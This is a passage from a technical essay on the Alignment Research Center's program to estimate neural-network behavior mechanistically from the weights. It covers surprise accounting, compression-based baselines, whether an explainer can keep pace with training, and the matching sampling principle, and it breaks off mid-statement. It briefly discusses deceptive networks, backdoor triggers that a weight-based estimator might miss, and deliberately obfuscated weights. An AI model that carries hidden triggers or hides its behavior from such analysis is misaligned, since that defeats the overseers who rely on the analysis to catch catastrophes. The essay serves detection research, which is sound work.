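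An estimator that checks its advice would need more time. ARC puts the extra factor at the length of the weights in bits, and the 800-bit network shows why. If the networks answer N inputs as if by tossing coins, the most extreme of the 2^800 settings has an average about 33 standard deviations from 50%. An estimator that guesses 50% then has a squared error of about 1,100/(4N), while testing m random inputs gives a squared error of 1/(4m). So the guess is good enough if N is more than 1,100 times m. If N is smaller, an estimator with 1,100 times the computing time can run the network on all N inputs. This factor is of the same order as the 800 bits in the weights. For a network with a trillion weights, it would be more than a trillion, and ARC does not expect anyone to be able to do that much computation.

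### A distribution in which the trained weights are typical

Counting bits of selection can show that a network's behavior has a reason, but not what the reason is. The current best guess of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that the way to communicate structure is through some form of compression. Its 2026 overview, by Michael Winer of ARC, starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

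Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that fewer than one in 2^c of the strings of n bits have a complexity of n − c or less. If a program 20 bits shorter than a network's weights can reproduce them, the weights belong to a group that makes up less than a millionth of all possible settings.

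Winer calls it a simple exercise to show that any strange property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. The standard argument is to list all the settings that have the property and give the network's position in the list. In the earlier example, about 2^300 of the 2^800 settings match all 500 outcomes, so 300 bits are enough to give the position. But the program that makes the list also has to contain the outcomes. If they came from coin tosses, they take another 500 bits, which brings the total back to 800. If they follow a rule that takes 50 bits to write down, the total is only about 350.

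The count of selection does not capture this distinction. Luck could produce a perfect match with 500 outcomes whether they are noise or follow a rule, but we can compress the weights only if the outcomes follow a rule. The "strange property" in this example is matching 500 coin tosses, which is strange only to someone who already has the list of tosses.

ARC wants to compress the network itself rather than its behavior. One word describes the behavior of the circuit that always outputs TRUE, but that word doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates produces that behavior.

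Kolmogorov complexity is still a poor measure of structure. A random string has the highest possible complexity, yet "it's random" describes everything important about it. Winer therefore uses sophistication, which is, informally, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. The remaining bits, which pick the string out of the set, should look random. For example, a string of 720 ones and 80 zeros in no particular order has a complexity of about 370 bits, but its sophistication is tiny because "strings of 800 bits with 720 ones" describes all its structure.

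If this worked for networks, the set would play the role that random circuits play in the no-coincidence conjecture, and the advice would describe the set. An estimator that is accurate for most members of the set would probably be accurate for the trained network too, as long as the network is a typical member. Winer describes this as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. ARC has good reason to want this because it already has an estimator that works well for one kind of random network.

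But a set can be easy to describe and still useless. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself, without human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program can output the entire network. The weights therefore have very low Kolmogorov complexity. Their sophistication is also very low, since the same short program specifies a set whose only member is the network. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. Classical theories of information seem to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, which Finzi and colleagues think is clearly wrong.

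The short program takes too long to run, because learning anything about the network from it would first require repeating the training. Winer suggests that the advice might instead be a sequence of programs, starting with the short one, in which each program is longer than the last but takes less time to run. The sequence would naturally end with the weights themselves, which take no time to reconstruct. A program in the middle might contain part of what AlphaZero discovered about good positions and rebuild the rest from that.

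Both measures have versions that limit the running time. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string, for example, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within a given number of steps. Unlike the original measures, these versions can be computed in principle, but they make structure depend on how much time is available. Cryptographers believe that a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a random one. Someone with unlimited time could find the seed and compress the string enormously, but the string looks random to anyone who has a realistic amount of time and doesn't know the seed.

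Finzi and colleagues build this dependence into a measure they call epiplexity. For a given data source and time limit, they look for the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The epiplexity is the amount of information in the model, and the unpredictable part counts as randomness. By this measure, computation can create structure, so a long training run that starts from a few simple rules can produce something from which an observer with limited time can learn a great deal. That seems right for AlphaZero. But they developed epiplexity to compare datasets, and they estimate it from the loss curves of networks trained on those datasets. ARC instead needs a description of one particular network's weights that an estimator can use.

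*Competing with sampling* contains a sketch of how an estimator could use one. The Alignment Research Center calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it quickly, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The plan has two parts:

- find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible;
- for any other program, let the advice be an efficient compression of it, check that the compression does rebuild the program, and then apply the estimator to the compression.

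The hope is that a method that works for random programs will work for all incompressible ones, because any structure that could make the method fail would also make the program compressible. Advice that points out such structure is easy to check, unlike an assertion of luck.

But the lucky network is a problem for the plan. Suppose that different settings of the weights give unrelated outputs, like fresh sets of coin tosses, and that a search keeps the network with the most extreme average output. Its weights look like any other random string, so there is probably no fast way to rebuild them from something shorter. The estimator would treat the network as typical and get its average wrong. A short program can produce these weights by repeating the search, but it is as slow as the search was. This is a reason to prefer Winer's sequence, which includes slow programs, although it is unclear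 how an estimator with little time could use them.

A distribution can also make trained weights typical too easily. One example is the distribution of all the networks that the same training procedure would produce from different random seeds. It has a short description, and the trained network is a typical draw from it by construction. But if nearly every seed led to a network that deceives its users, a deceptive network would be typical too, and comparing it with the others would reveal nothing unusual. For ARC's purposes, the description must therefore also be detailed enough for an estimator to work out from it what a typical network does.

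ARC does not have such a description for any interesting case. Winer says this part of its work is full of "half-baked thoughts" because ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC also lacks a complete list of the kinds of structure a network can have, a good way to encode them, and a full account of what an estimator should do once someone has pointed them out. Winer thinks good toy examples would be a major advance and would see continued failure to find any as a serious warning sign.

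### What each baseline counts as structure

The three baselines give different verdicts on the same networks:

| Network | Random initialization | Random weights plus selection | Distribution in which the weights are typical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 bits of weights that match 500 coin tosses | A 1-in-2^500 event that needs a reason | A thorough search is reason enough | No structure, since the weights do not compress |
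| The same, but the 500 outcomes follow a short rule | Just as improbable | A thorough search is still enough | The rule is structure |
| The best of a million coin-tossing networks | A one-in-a-million event | 20 bits of luck | Only a slow program accounts for the luck |
| AlphaZero | Its skill needs a reason | Its skill needs a reason, because it extends to far more positions than luck could cover | Its structure is whatever the sequence of programs contains |

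Random initialization is the easiest baseline to define, and it is the only one of the three with a theorem like Dunbar and Aaronson's. But it makes too many results appear to need an explanation, including those due to pure luck. The count of selection is the best of the three for deciding whether a network's performance needs a reason at all, because it requires little more than the size of the network and the amount of data. However, it is conservative, and it can't settle the question for networks that are large compared with their data, even when they have learned a simple rule.

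Only the third baseline could supply the content of an explanation, but it barely exists. Its hardest cases, AlphaZero and the lucky network, both have short descriptions. Each describes the process that produced the network, so someone who had watched that process would know it from the start, but it would be very hard to recover from the finished weights.

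## The argument that the search for a model can also find its explanation

ARC's plan to build an explanation during training comes from an argument Christiano made in 2022 about the computation required. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three problems: defining explanations formally, finding them, and checking whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation. Christiano expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. But he had no simple intuitive reason to think that finding explanations would be feasible, and he called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

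A useful explanation has to distinguish between different mechanisms that lead to the same prediction. Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. It might work out how light reflects off a person in front of the camera, or that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. In Christiano's deliberately simple example, one neuron represents whether a person is there, and finding that neuron is the hard part. He doesn't expect real networks to be this simple, but he thinks ARC and ordinary interpretability researchers would both have to find the network's representation of the person, whatever form it takes. If the search is hopeless for ARC, it is probably hopeless for much of interpretability too.

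### A search with a score

If explanations have a formal definition and an algorithm can check them, then finding one is a search with an objective that a computer can evaluate. The search could still be hard, and one could object that ARC has only moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". Christiano answers that much of the traditional difficulty lies in defining what we want, so a well-posed search problem would be progress even if the search turned out to be intractable.

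ARC had no such score in 2022. It now generally uses surprise accounting or a simpler method described in ARC's *AlgZoo*. In that method, a mechanistic estimator uses the explanation to estimate the network's accuracy, and the score depends on how close it gets with a given amount of compute. For a network that picks one of ten numbers, one can estimate an accuracy of 10% without any analysis. If the network is nearly always right, that estimate is poor, and a good explanation should improve it.

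Christiano's next step is a "very simple hope" that explanations have fewer parameters than the models they explain. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If the behavior to explain is that the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output, the hope is that an argument for this correlation needs at most 175 billion parameters.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a reason to expect this. An object with much more non-redundant structure than its size allows would itself be an outrageous coincidence. For example, suppose ten unrelated features each occur in one in 2^100 random networks. Among the 2^800 networks with 800 bits of weights, the expected number that have all ten is 2^(−200). A network of this size should therefore have at most about eight such features. Under surprise accounting, pointing out eight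 of them takes 800 bits, the same as the weights.

If an explanation is no larger than its model, an exhaustive search can find the explanation at least as fast as it can find the model. For example, 800 bits of weights have 2^800 possible settings, and there are at most 2^800 explanations of 800 bits.

For a random search that stops at the first good model, however, the argument requires an explanation that is no harder to find than the model, whatever its size. In the earlier example, 2^300 of the 2^800 settings matched 500 outcomes, so random guessing finds one in about 2^500 tries. If only one 800-bit explanation works, guessing it takes about 2^800 tries, even though it is no larger than the network. A large explanation could still meet the requirement if a great many others would work just as well.

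### One step at a time

Local search is a more realistic method than exhaustive search, which nobody uses to find large networks. It tries random changes to the current model and keeps those that lower the loss. For this case, ARC needs the claim about size to hold at each step. It must be possible to turn a good explanation of the current model into a good explanation of the next one with a change no larger than the change to the model.

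Suppose about one in 1,024 random changes improves the model by the required amount. This is a 10-bit change, and finding it takes about a thousand tries. If updating the explanation also requires a 10-bit change, that takes about another thousand tries, but a 20-bit change takes about a million. Over a million steps, the search for the model makes about a billion tries, and the search for the explanation makes about a billion in the first case or a trillion in the second. Even five extra bits per step would multiply the number of tries by 32. Each try also has to take about the same time in both searches. If scoring an explanation takes a hundred times as long as measuring the model's loss, the search for the explanation takes a hundred times as long as the search for the model, even with the same number of tries.

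Finding a hundred changes of ten bits each takes about 100,000 tries in total if the explainer finds them one at a time, but about 2^1,000 if it guesses all 1,000 bits at once. The argument therefore applies to an explainer that follows the training from the start. It is much weaker for one that receives only the finished weights, unless the score also rewards partial explanations of the finished model. Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center gives the risk that deliberate obfuscation could make finished weights impossible to analyze as another reason to follow the training.

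The claim about each step could fail in at least two ways. One is that a small change to a model can make a lot of its explanation obsolete. If a network sorts numbers from smallest to largest and a small change reverses the order, an explanation that mentions the order in a thousand places needs a thousand edits. An explanation that defines the order once and then refers back to it needs only one. So whether the claim is true depends partly on the language in which explanations are written, and ARC has not settled on one.

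Structure that appears only after many steps is a harder case for the explainer. Fifty changes of ten bits might each lower the loss for a reason that is easy to state. The next ten-bit change might then connect their results into a mechanism that takes 100 new bits to explain. Finding that change takes a thousand more tries, but finding the explanation takes about 10^30 unless part of the new explanation already improves the score. Christiano's argument assumes that this rarely or never happens.

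### Why small size is not enough for gradient descent

Christiano says least about gradient descent, the method people use in practice. He writes that it is more complicated to analyze, but that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and then moves all the weights at once, so the number of tries a random search would need is a poor guide to how much computation gradient descent needs. The size of the explanation still matters because it affects how much computation each step takes. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations to be about as small as the network so that calculating the slopes takes no longer for the explanation than for the network. But keeping the explanation small doesn't limit the number of steps or the risk that following the slopes fails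 to find one.

A standard example is a rule with 100 switches and a secret subset of them. The output is 1 if an odd number of the switches in the subset are on. Naming the subset takes only 100 bits. But any wrong guess at the subset predicts the output correctly for exactly half of the possible switch positions, whether it is wrong about one switch or fifty. Because the accuracy of a wrong guess does not depend on how close it is, gradient descent has practically no slope to follow.

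This is not yet a counterexample to Christiano's claim, because gradient descent would have the same trouble finding a network that computes the rule. In a counterexample, gradient descent would find the network but not its explanation.

ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE shows how this could happen. The 15-bit pattern in its NOT gates lowered the total surprise only slightly, and the seven-bit correspondence between its AND and OR gates helped only in combination with that pattern. A local search that finds the pattern first and then the correspondence needs about 33,000 tries. If the pattern had raised the total surprise slightly, a search that keeps only improvements would have rejected it and had to find all 22 bits at once, which would have taken about four million tries.

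Researchers have had decades to find architectures and loss functions that suit gradient descent. They might be able to do the same for explanations, for example by choosing a format in which a partial explanation usually has some value. But that is a further assumption, and it does not follow from explanations being small.

### Gliders

Christiano himself gives a counterexample to the hope that explanations are always smaller than models. It comes from the Game of Life, which is played on an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Christiano estimates that the rules take perhaps 200 bits to express.

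A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose a model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the state of two cells, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, we would see A alive and then B alive 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. If this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often, the explanation could be that gliders travel from A to B.

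The glider is consistent with the hope about size, because it fits in a three-by-three square of cells and nine bits can describe it. But Christiano points out that some other correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Describing such a pattern can take 250 bits, 50 more than the rules, which multiplies the number of candidates in an exhaustive search by about 10^15. A correlation could depend on a still larger pattern, so there is no limit to how much larger than the rules an explanation can be.

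This doesn't contradict the argument that a network can hold only a limited amount of structure. There are 2^250 ways to fill 250 cells, so it would not be surprising if some of them did something remarkable without anyone having to select the rules for it.

Christiano's repair uses the fact that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it appears often enough when the model runs. In the random grid, a given square of nine cells starts as a particular glider with probability 0.1^5 × 0.9^4, or about 1 in 150,000. A grid of a million cells should therefore start with six or seven of them. An explainer that simulates random cells with the same amount of compute as the model will find gliders about as quickly as they appear in the model, without having to guess their shape. ARC concludes that one can hope to find gliders with a search that uses less compute than running the model once.

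The same reasoning applies to larger patterns. If 25 of the 250 cells are alive, the probability that the pattern appears at a given place in the starting grid is about 10^(−35). In a grid of 10^35 cells, we would expect about one copy, and a single run of that model would use as much computation as a very long search. In a much smaller grid, the pattern will almost never be present at the start, so it can't account for a large correlation unless the rules tend to produce it later. In that case, the rules will also produce it in the explainer's simulation.

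The revised claim is that finding the explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. Explaining structure that training put into the weights would take at most as much compute as the training did, and explaining structure that arises only while the model runs would take at most as much as running it. Christiano called this bound the key conjecture and said only that it looked plausible, since ARC had not yet found clear counterexamples. He hoped to make progress through a related question, which ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses in more detail.

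### Does the repair generalize?

The repair works well for gliders partly because they are easy to notice. A glider is compact and keeps its shape as it moves, and each cell in the Game of Life affects only its immediate neighbors in the next step. So an explainer can find gliders by comparing nearby patches of the grid.

But a model can produce a correlation without showing which parts are responsible. Suppose a correlation depended on three cells at unrelated places in a grid of a million cells. There are about 1.7 × 10^17 such triples, while one step of the model updates only a million cells. Every simulation would include the right triple, but the explainer might still be unable to identify it. In the Game of Life, influence spreads so slowly that we can rule out most triples over short times. This is harder in a neural network because, in the simplest kind, each neuron takes input from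 every neuron in the previous layer. So the repair needs a further assumption, that an explainer can find the relevant structure with about as much computation as the model uses to produce it.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, would be a good test. They resemble the Game of Life in this respect, and they can in principle carry out any computation. The Alignment Research Center thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in random recurrent networks than in random multilayer perceptrons. It therefore expects the recurrent networks' average output to be much harder to estimate, and in 2025 it listed the problem as future work.

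ARC also considers random computer programs that must halt after a million steps. Its matching sampling principle implies that some mechanistic estimator, without any advice, is on average at least as accurate for these programs as random sampling with the same compute. Given more time, the estimator must converge to the right answer for every program, including the rare ones with sophisticated structure. ARC expects that the estimator would probably search systematically for structure, since nobody supplies an explanation. This search would be much like the search for gliders, but it would have to work for every kind of structure a program can have. ARC calls the claim "arguably bold".

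A trained network can have both kinds of structure. An explainer might keep up with gradient descent during training and still leave the estimator some searching to do each time it analyzes the network. That would be acceptable if the extra searching takes about as much compute as running the network, but the Game of Life example doesn't show that it always does.

### Two bets and their odds

Christiano's 2026 plan combines the bet that explanations exist with the much riskier bet that finding them is only a little harder than finding the network. To support the first bet, *Returning to ARC* gives examples of computational experiments with surprising results. Simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or an algorithm that should solve 1% of random logic puzzles might solve 99%. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was happening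 well enough for their analysis to approximately match the experiment. He expects the same of neural networks, which he regards as more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

Christiano's evidence for the bet about how much work explanation takes is that mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and he hopes that with the right setup it could find explanations for them too. He calls this a bold hypothesis about scaling laws, meaning how fast the work of finding and the work of explaining grow. He thinks the history of mathematics gives some reason for optimism but still puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

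Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Besides winning the bet on compute, ARC would have to extend its methods to networks trained on real-world data and make estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. If the bet on compute had a 40% chance, for instance, everything else would need a 25% chance for the total to come to 10%.

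In 2022, Christiano expected ARC to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its effort on finding explanations automatically. He now thinks that finding explanations at all will probably be the fundamental bottleneck, and he is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

A commenter dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that it might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". If P equaled NP, we could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. ARC needs explanations only for models that someone has already found, and it allows about as much work for finding the explanation as for finding the model. If a model took 2^200 tries to find, an explanation that also took 2^200 tries to find would satisfy ARC's claim.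 For a handwritten program, such as a chess program, Christiano expects someone will have to write some of the explanation by hand too. He conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

ARC does not seem to have published a fuller argument since then for its bet that an explainer can keep up with training. Winer's overview, still the newest post on ARC's blog in November 2026, describes the plan to follow training but does not show that this is possible. *Competing with sampling* discusses a version of the plan in which the explanation is a compression of the weights. If training has enough time to find weights with special structure, ARC considers it unclear whether an explainer would have enough time to find the matching compression.

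### How far the history of mathematics helps

The history of mathematics is much better evidence that explanations exist than that they can be found with limited resources. An explanation that took a century to find supports the first claim but counts against the second.

In 1978, the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient in the expansion of a famous function from number theory, is one more than 196,883. The smaller number comes from the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries with no obvious connection to that function. Noticing this took a single addition, but Richard Borcherds did not prove the connection behind it until 1992, using tools that came partly from physics. Whether the discovery was much easier than its explanation depends on whether we count the great deal of work other people had already done to calculate the two numbers.

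The Hadamard conjecture is harder to reconcile with Christiano's optimism. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that such tables exist for every size that is a multiple of four. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices with 100 rows is about 2^(−8,000), yet such matrices exist. Mathematicians can explain this case because they have special constructions for many sizes, including 100. But they have long believed the whole conjecture without knowing a simple reason why every multiple of four should work. By ARC's standards, either such a reason exists or the conjecture is false.

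The length of a mathematical explanation is also hard to measure. The usual heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes is short and seems no more complicated than the statement itself. But mathematicians write such arguments in ordinary prose and have no formal language for them comparable to those for proofs. Claims that explanations are about as simple as the facts they explain therefore rest largely on judgment.

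The record is also selective. Mathematicians choose problems partly because they expect to make progress on them, and phenomena that nobody can explain tend to attract less attention. ARC can't select in this way, because it wants to explain all of a network's structure. A network also learns some facts about its training data that no analysis of the network could explain further, a difficulty that pure mathematics doesn't have.

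Even if every mathematical phenomenon had turned out to be easy to explain, we would still know little about how the effort of explaining something grows with the effort of finding it. Suppose the hours needed to explain something are the square of the hours needed to find it. A result that took ten hours to find would then take 100 hours to explain, which mathematicians would not consider strange. But a network that took ten million processor-hours to train would take 10^14 to explain, ten million times as many. The cases people have worked through by hand are too small, and the time they took is too poorly recorded, to rule this out.

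ARC's task may be easier than that of mathematicians in one respect, because an explainer that follows training has access to every change to the weights and the examples that caused it. Mathematicians usually find a phenomenon without any record of how it arose. Christiano's comparison leaves out this advantage, which could be large, judging by the difference between 100,000 tries and 2^1,000.

Odds of somewhat less than even therefore look defensible, or perhaps a little generous, but little evidence supports any number. The obvious test would be to train networks of increasing size and compare how fast the compute needed to train them and the compute needed to explain them grow. ARC would first need some trained networks that it can fully explain. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining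 the tiny ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

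## A precise version with an explainer that runs alongside training

To compare the compute needed to train a network with the compute needed to explain it, ARC needs a test of whether an explanation is good enough. The quantities that matter in a trained network are averages, and an estimator outputs a number that one can compare with the true average to measure its error. The verifier V doesn't supply such a test because it only accepts or rejects.

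In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had only a list of properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalls that it was always confusing why an explanation needed any particular formal property. ARC now defines an explanation by its use, as a string that lets an algorithm make good estimates by deduction. It judges these estimates against random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Before adopting this standard, ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. It generally considers the new standard easier to meet than surprise accounting's standard for full understanding.

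The average that matters most to ARC is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, reads the model's output and gives 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the detector gives 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The independence of these conditions is a fact about the structure of the detector and the model, and anyone who knows it can multiply the three probabilities to get 10^(−18). Measuring those probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while seeing a single catastrophe would take about 10^18.

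### What "mechanistic" means

An estimator that ran the network on random inputs would trivially match sampling, so ARC requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this term, but the rough idea is that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure. Hilton says a mechanistic estimator may generalize from one example to another only if it can identify the actual reason the generalization holds.

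Suppose a simple analysis of a network's weights suggests an average output of 0. A mechanistic estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because the runs give information about only those 100 inputs. If the network always outputs 1, this answer is almost as wrong as possible. ARC accepts this error because it believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that the estimator should not answer 1 until it has that explanation.

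Winer's newer working definition, in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule applies to every part of the network as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator must not rely on them doing so in general. It also must not construct a complicated new object from the weights, test it on 100 samples and rely on the average, since this would reintroduce sampling at an intermediate step.

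Random choices are still allowed, as Winer shows with an example from number theory. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number. Suppose we want to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30, and we pick 1,000 of them at random and get +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated. The values we didn't sample then have an expected sum of zero, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

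If the function behaves like a series of coin tosses, its true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate. Both methods used the same randomly chosen numbers, so ARC's older rule of thumb of checking whether an algorithm avoids random sampling doesn't always give the right answer.

The mechanistic estimate could also be terrible if either presumption were false. ARC is betting that some argument would then reveal the pattern, and that someone could give this argument to the estimator as advice. The reason to believe this is Gowers's no-coincidence principle.

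Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify most algorithms as mechanistic or not fairly confidently, with few edge cases remaining, but can't yet write a definition for other people to apply. This makes the principle hard to refute. Researchers can show that a particular mechanistic estimator matches sampling, but to show that none does, they would have to know exactly which algorithms count as mechanistic. The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't have this problem, because every term in it has a formal definition.

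### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, which reads a string x of random bits and outputs a number. For ARC's main purpose, M_θ combines the model and the catastrophe detector. The inputs of interest need not look random, because M_θ can begin with a generator that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals. The estimator G receives θ, the advice π and a tolerance ε, and must estimate the average of M_θ(x) over all x.

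In its first attempt at a statement, the Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture (the layout of a network, without the values of its weights) has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is advice π no longer than order |θ| with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time of order 1/ε² forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the network on one input;
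- (G(θ, π, ε) − avg_x M_θ(x))² ≤ ε² Var_x M_θ(x);
- G is mechanistic.

Here |θ| is the length of the weights in bits, avg_x and Var_x are the average and variance over random x, and "order" means up to a constant factor. The time and error limits come from sampling, because the average of m random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/m. For ε = 0.01, G can run for about as long as 10,000 forward passes take, and its squared error can be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate can be off by at most half a percentage point.

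G must be the same for all settings of the weights, so any information about a particular network has to come from θ or π. If a single estimator worked for every computer program with a fixed time limit, given advice about each program, it would also work for every architecture. This is because a network with weights θ is itself a program, only a constant longer than θ.

The error limit is easy to meet when the network's output is nearly always 0. In the example with three conditions, a catastrophe has probability 10^(−18), and the variance is about the same. With a million forward passes, the limit on the squared error is 10^(−24). An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^(−36), well within the limit, but it is useless for safety. Sampling would almost always give zero too, so matching sampling is easy here.

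ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling for every θ will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, and it expects trained networks to have that structure. This seems reasonable, since such an estimator would have to use structure to keep up with sampling at larger budgets. But the formal statement doesn't imply that the estimator will do better than sampling, which is the part that matters for rare catastrophes.

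### A circuit that depends on ten of its hundred inputs

To explain why it believes the principle, ARC describes a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests that the circuit outputs 1 for half of its inputs, but the true share is 49%. If the 2^100 outputs were separate coin tosses, a gap of one percentage point would be more than 20 trillion standard deviations, so something in the circuit's structure must account for the gap.

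Different gates may use the same inputs. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is 1 only if all three bits are 1, which happens for one input in eight. Treating the two halves as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Given advice that x₂ is repeated, the estimator can correct this to 1/8 without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first ten bits. There are then 1,024 distinct cases, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of them. Coin tosses would give 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so chance easily explains a shortfall of ten. The gap seemed impossible only because the calculation treated all 2^100 inputs as separate cases.

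The advice for this circuit is a note that only the first ten bits matter. It doesn't include the 49% figure, because no structure explains it. G has to compute that figure by setting the other 90 bits to zero, running all 1,024 cases and counting how many output 1. This is a full count rather than a sample, because the advice implies that there are no other cases to consider. If G has less time, it runs as many cases as it can and adds one half to the count for each case it hasn't run.

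For circuits of this kind, whose 1,024 outputs are as good as coin tosses, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | G with the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

With 16 runs, G is much more accurate than sampling because it starts from a sensible estimate of 50% and barely moves from it. With 1,024 runs, its answer is exact. Its advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where its squared error is a quarter of sampling's. That is a small gain for an estimator that uses complete knowledge of the circuit's structure, which is why ARC asks for estimators that match sampling in every case, not ones that always beat it by a wide margin.

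Without the advice, G would do worse than sampling. It would treat the 2^100 inputs as separate cases, so even after a million runs its estimate would be practically 50%, which is one percentage point off. Sampling with a million runs is typically off by a twentieth of a percentage point. Hilton makes the same argument about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. If a trigger is present in 1% of inputs, a sampler will find it within a few hundred runs, but an estimator that works from the weights may have no efficient way to notice it unless the advice describes it.

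For real networks, the advice would be less tidy. In the formal principle, the advice is a string of bits with no set format. It might specify which correlations between neurons the estimator should track when there is no time to track them all. Hilton expects such advice to be necessary for trained networks, because unusual correlations among many neurons can matter much more in them than in random ones.

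### Why the question includes a random context

Nothing in the first attempt prevents π from simply stating the network's average output, which G could then copy. The Alignment Research Center closes this loophole by requiring G to answer many questions with the same advice. The network now reads two strings, a context c and an input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly drawn c. The limit on the error becomes

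avg_c (G(θ, π, c, ε) − avg_x M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² avg_c Var_x M_θ(c, x).

π is chosen before c is drawn, so the advice cannot depend on the context. Suppose the circuit with ten relevant bits also reads a 50-bit context, and each context gives a new pattern of 1,024 outputs. There are now 2^50 different averages, far too many for the advice to list if the circuit is of ordinary size. But the note about the ten bits is as short as before, and G can run the 1,024 cases for whichever context it receives. The remedy works only when there are many more contexts than the advice has room for, because with a three-bit context π could still list all eight averages.

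G only has to be accurate on average over contexts c, because c might encode a computer program that the network then runs on x. If G had to be accurate for every c, it would have to estimate the average output of even the most difficult program, with no advice about that program. ARC considers this too strong a requirement.

With the context added, this is the matching sampling principle that ARC stands behind. It covers more than the simplest kind of sampling. Suppose someone has a clever sampling method that gives the right answer on average and has a small variance. We can treat the whole method as a new network, with its coin tosses as the input x. At ε = 1, the principle gives G the time of about one run of this new network and allows a squared error no larger than its variance. G then does at least as well as the clever method in about the same time. (The argument has a gap, because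 the principle allows a different G for each architecture, so nobody is guaranteed a single G that beats every method.)

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) go further in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They conjecture that a mechanistic method with access to the process that selected a network's weights can match any estimation procedure, because checking things blindly should never work better than choosing deliberately what to check. They call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

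### The train-and-explain version

The principle so far guarantees that advice exists for every θ but gives no way to find it. The train-and-explain version adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed contains all the randomness of the training run, including the initial weights and the random choice of examples at each step. The explainer E receives the same seed and produces advice E(s), with a running time at most on the order of T's.

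Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training. In the Alignment Research Center's picture, it builds up the advice in parallel while T builds up structure in the weights. The full statement is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every T, there is an explainer E with which G is mechanistic, takes time of order 1/ε² forward passes, and satisfies

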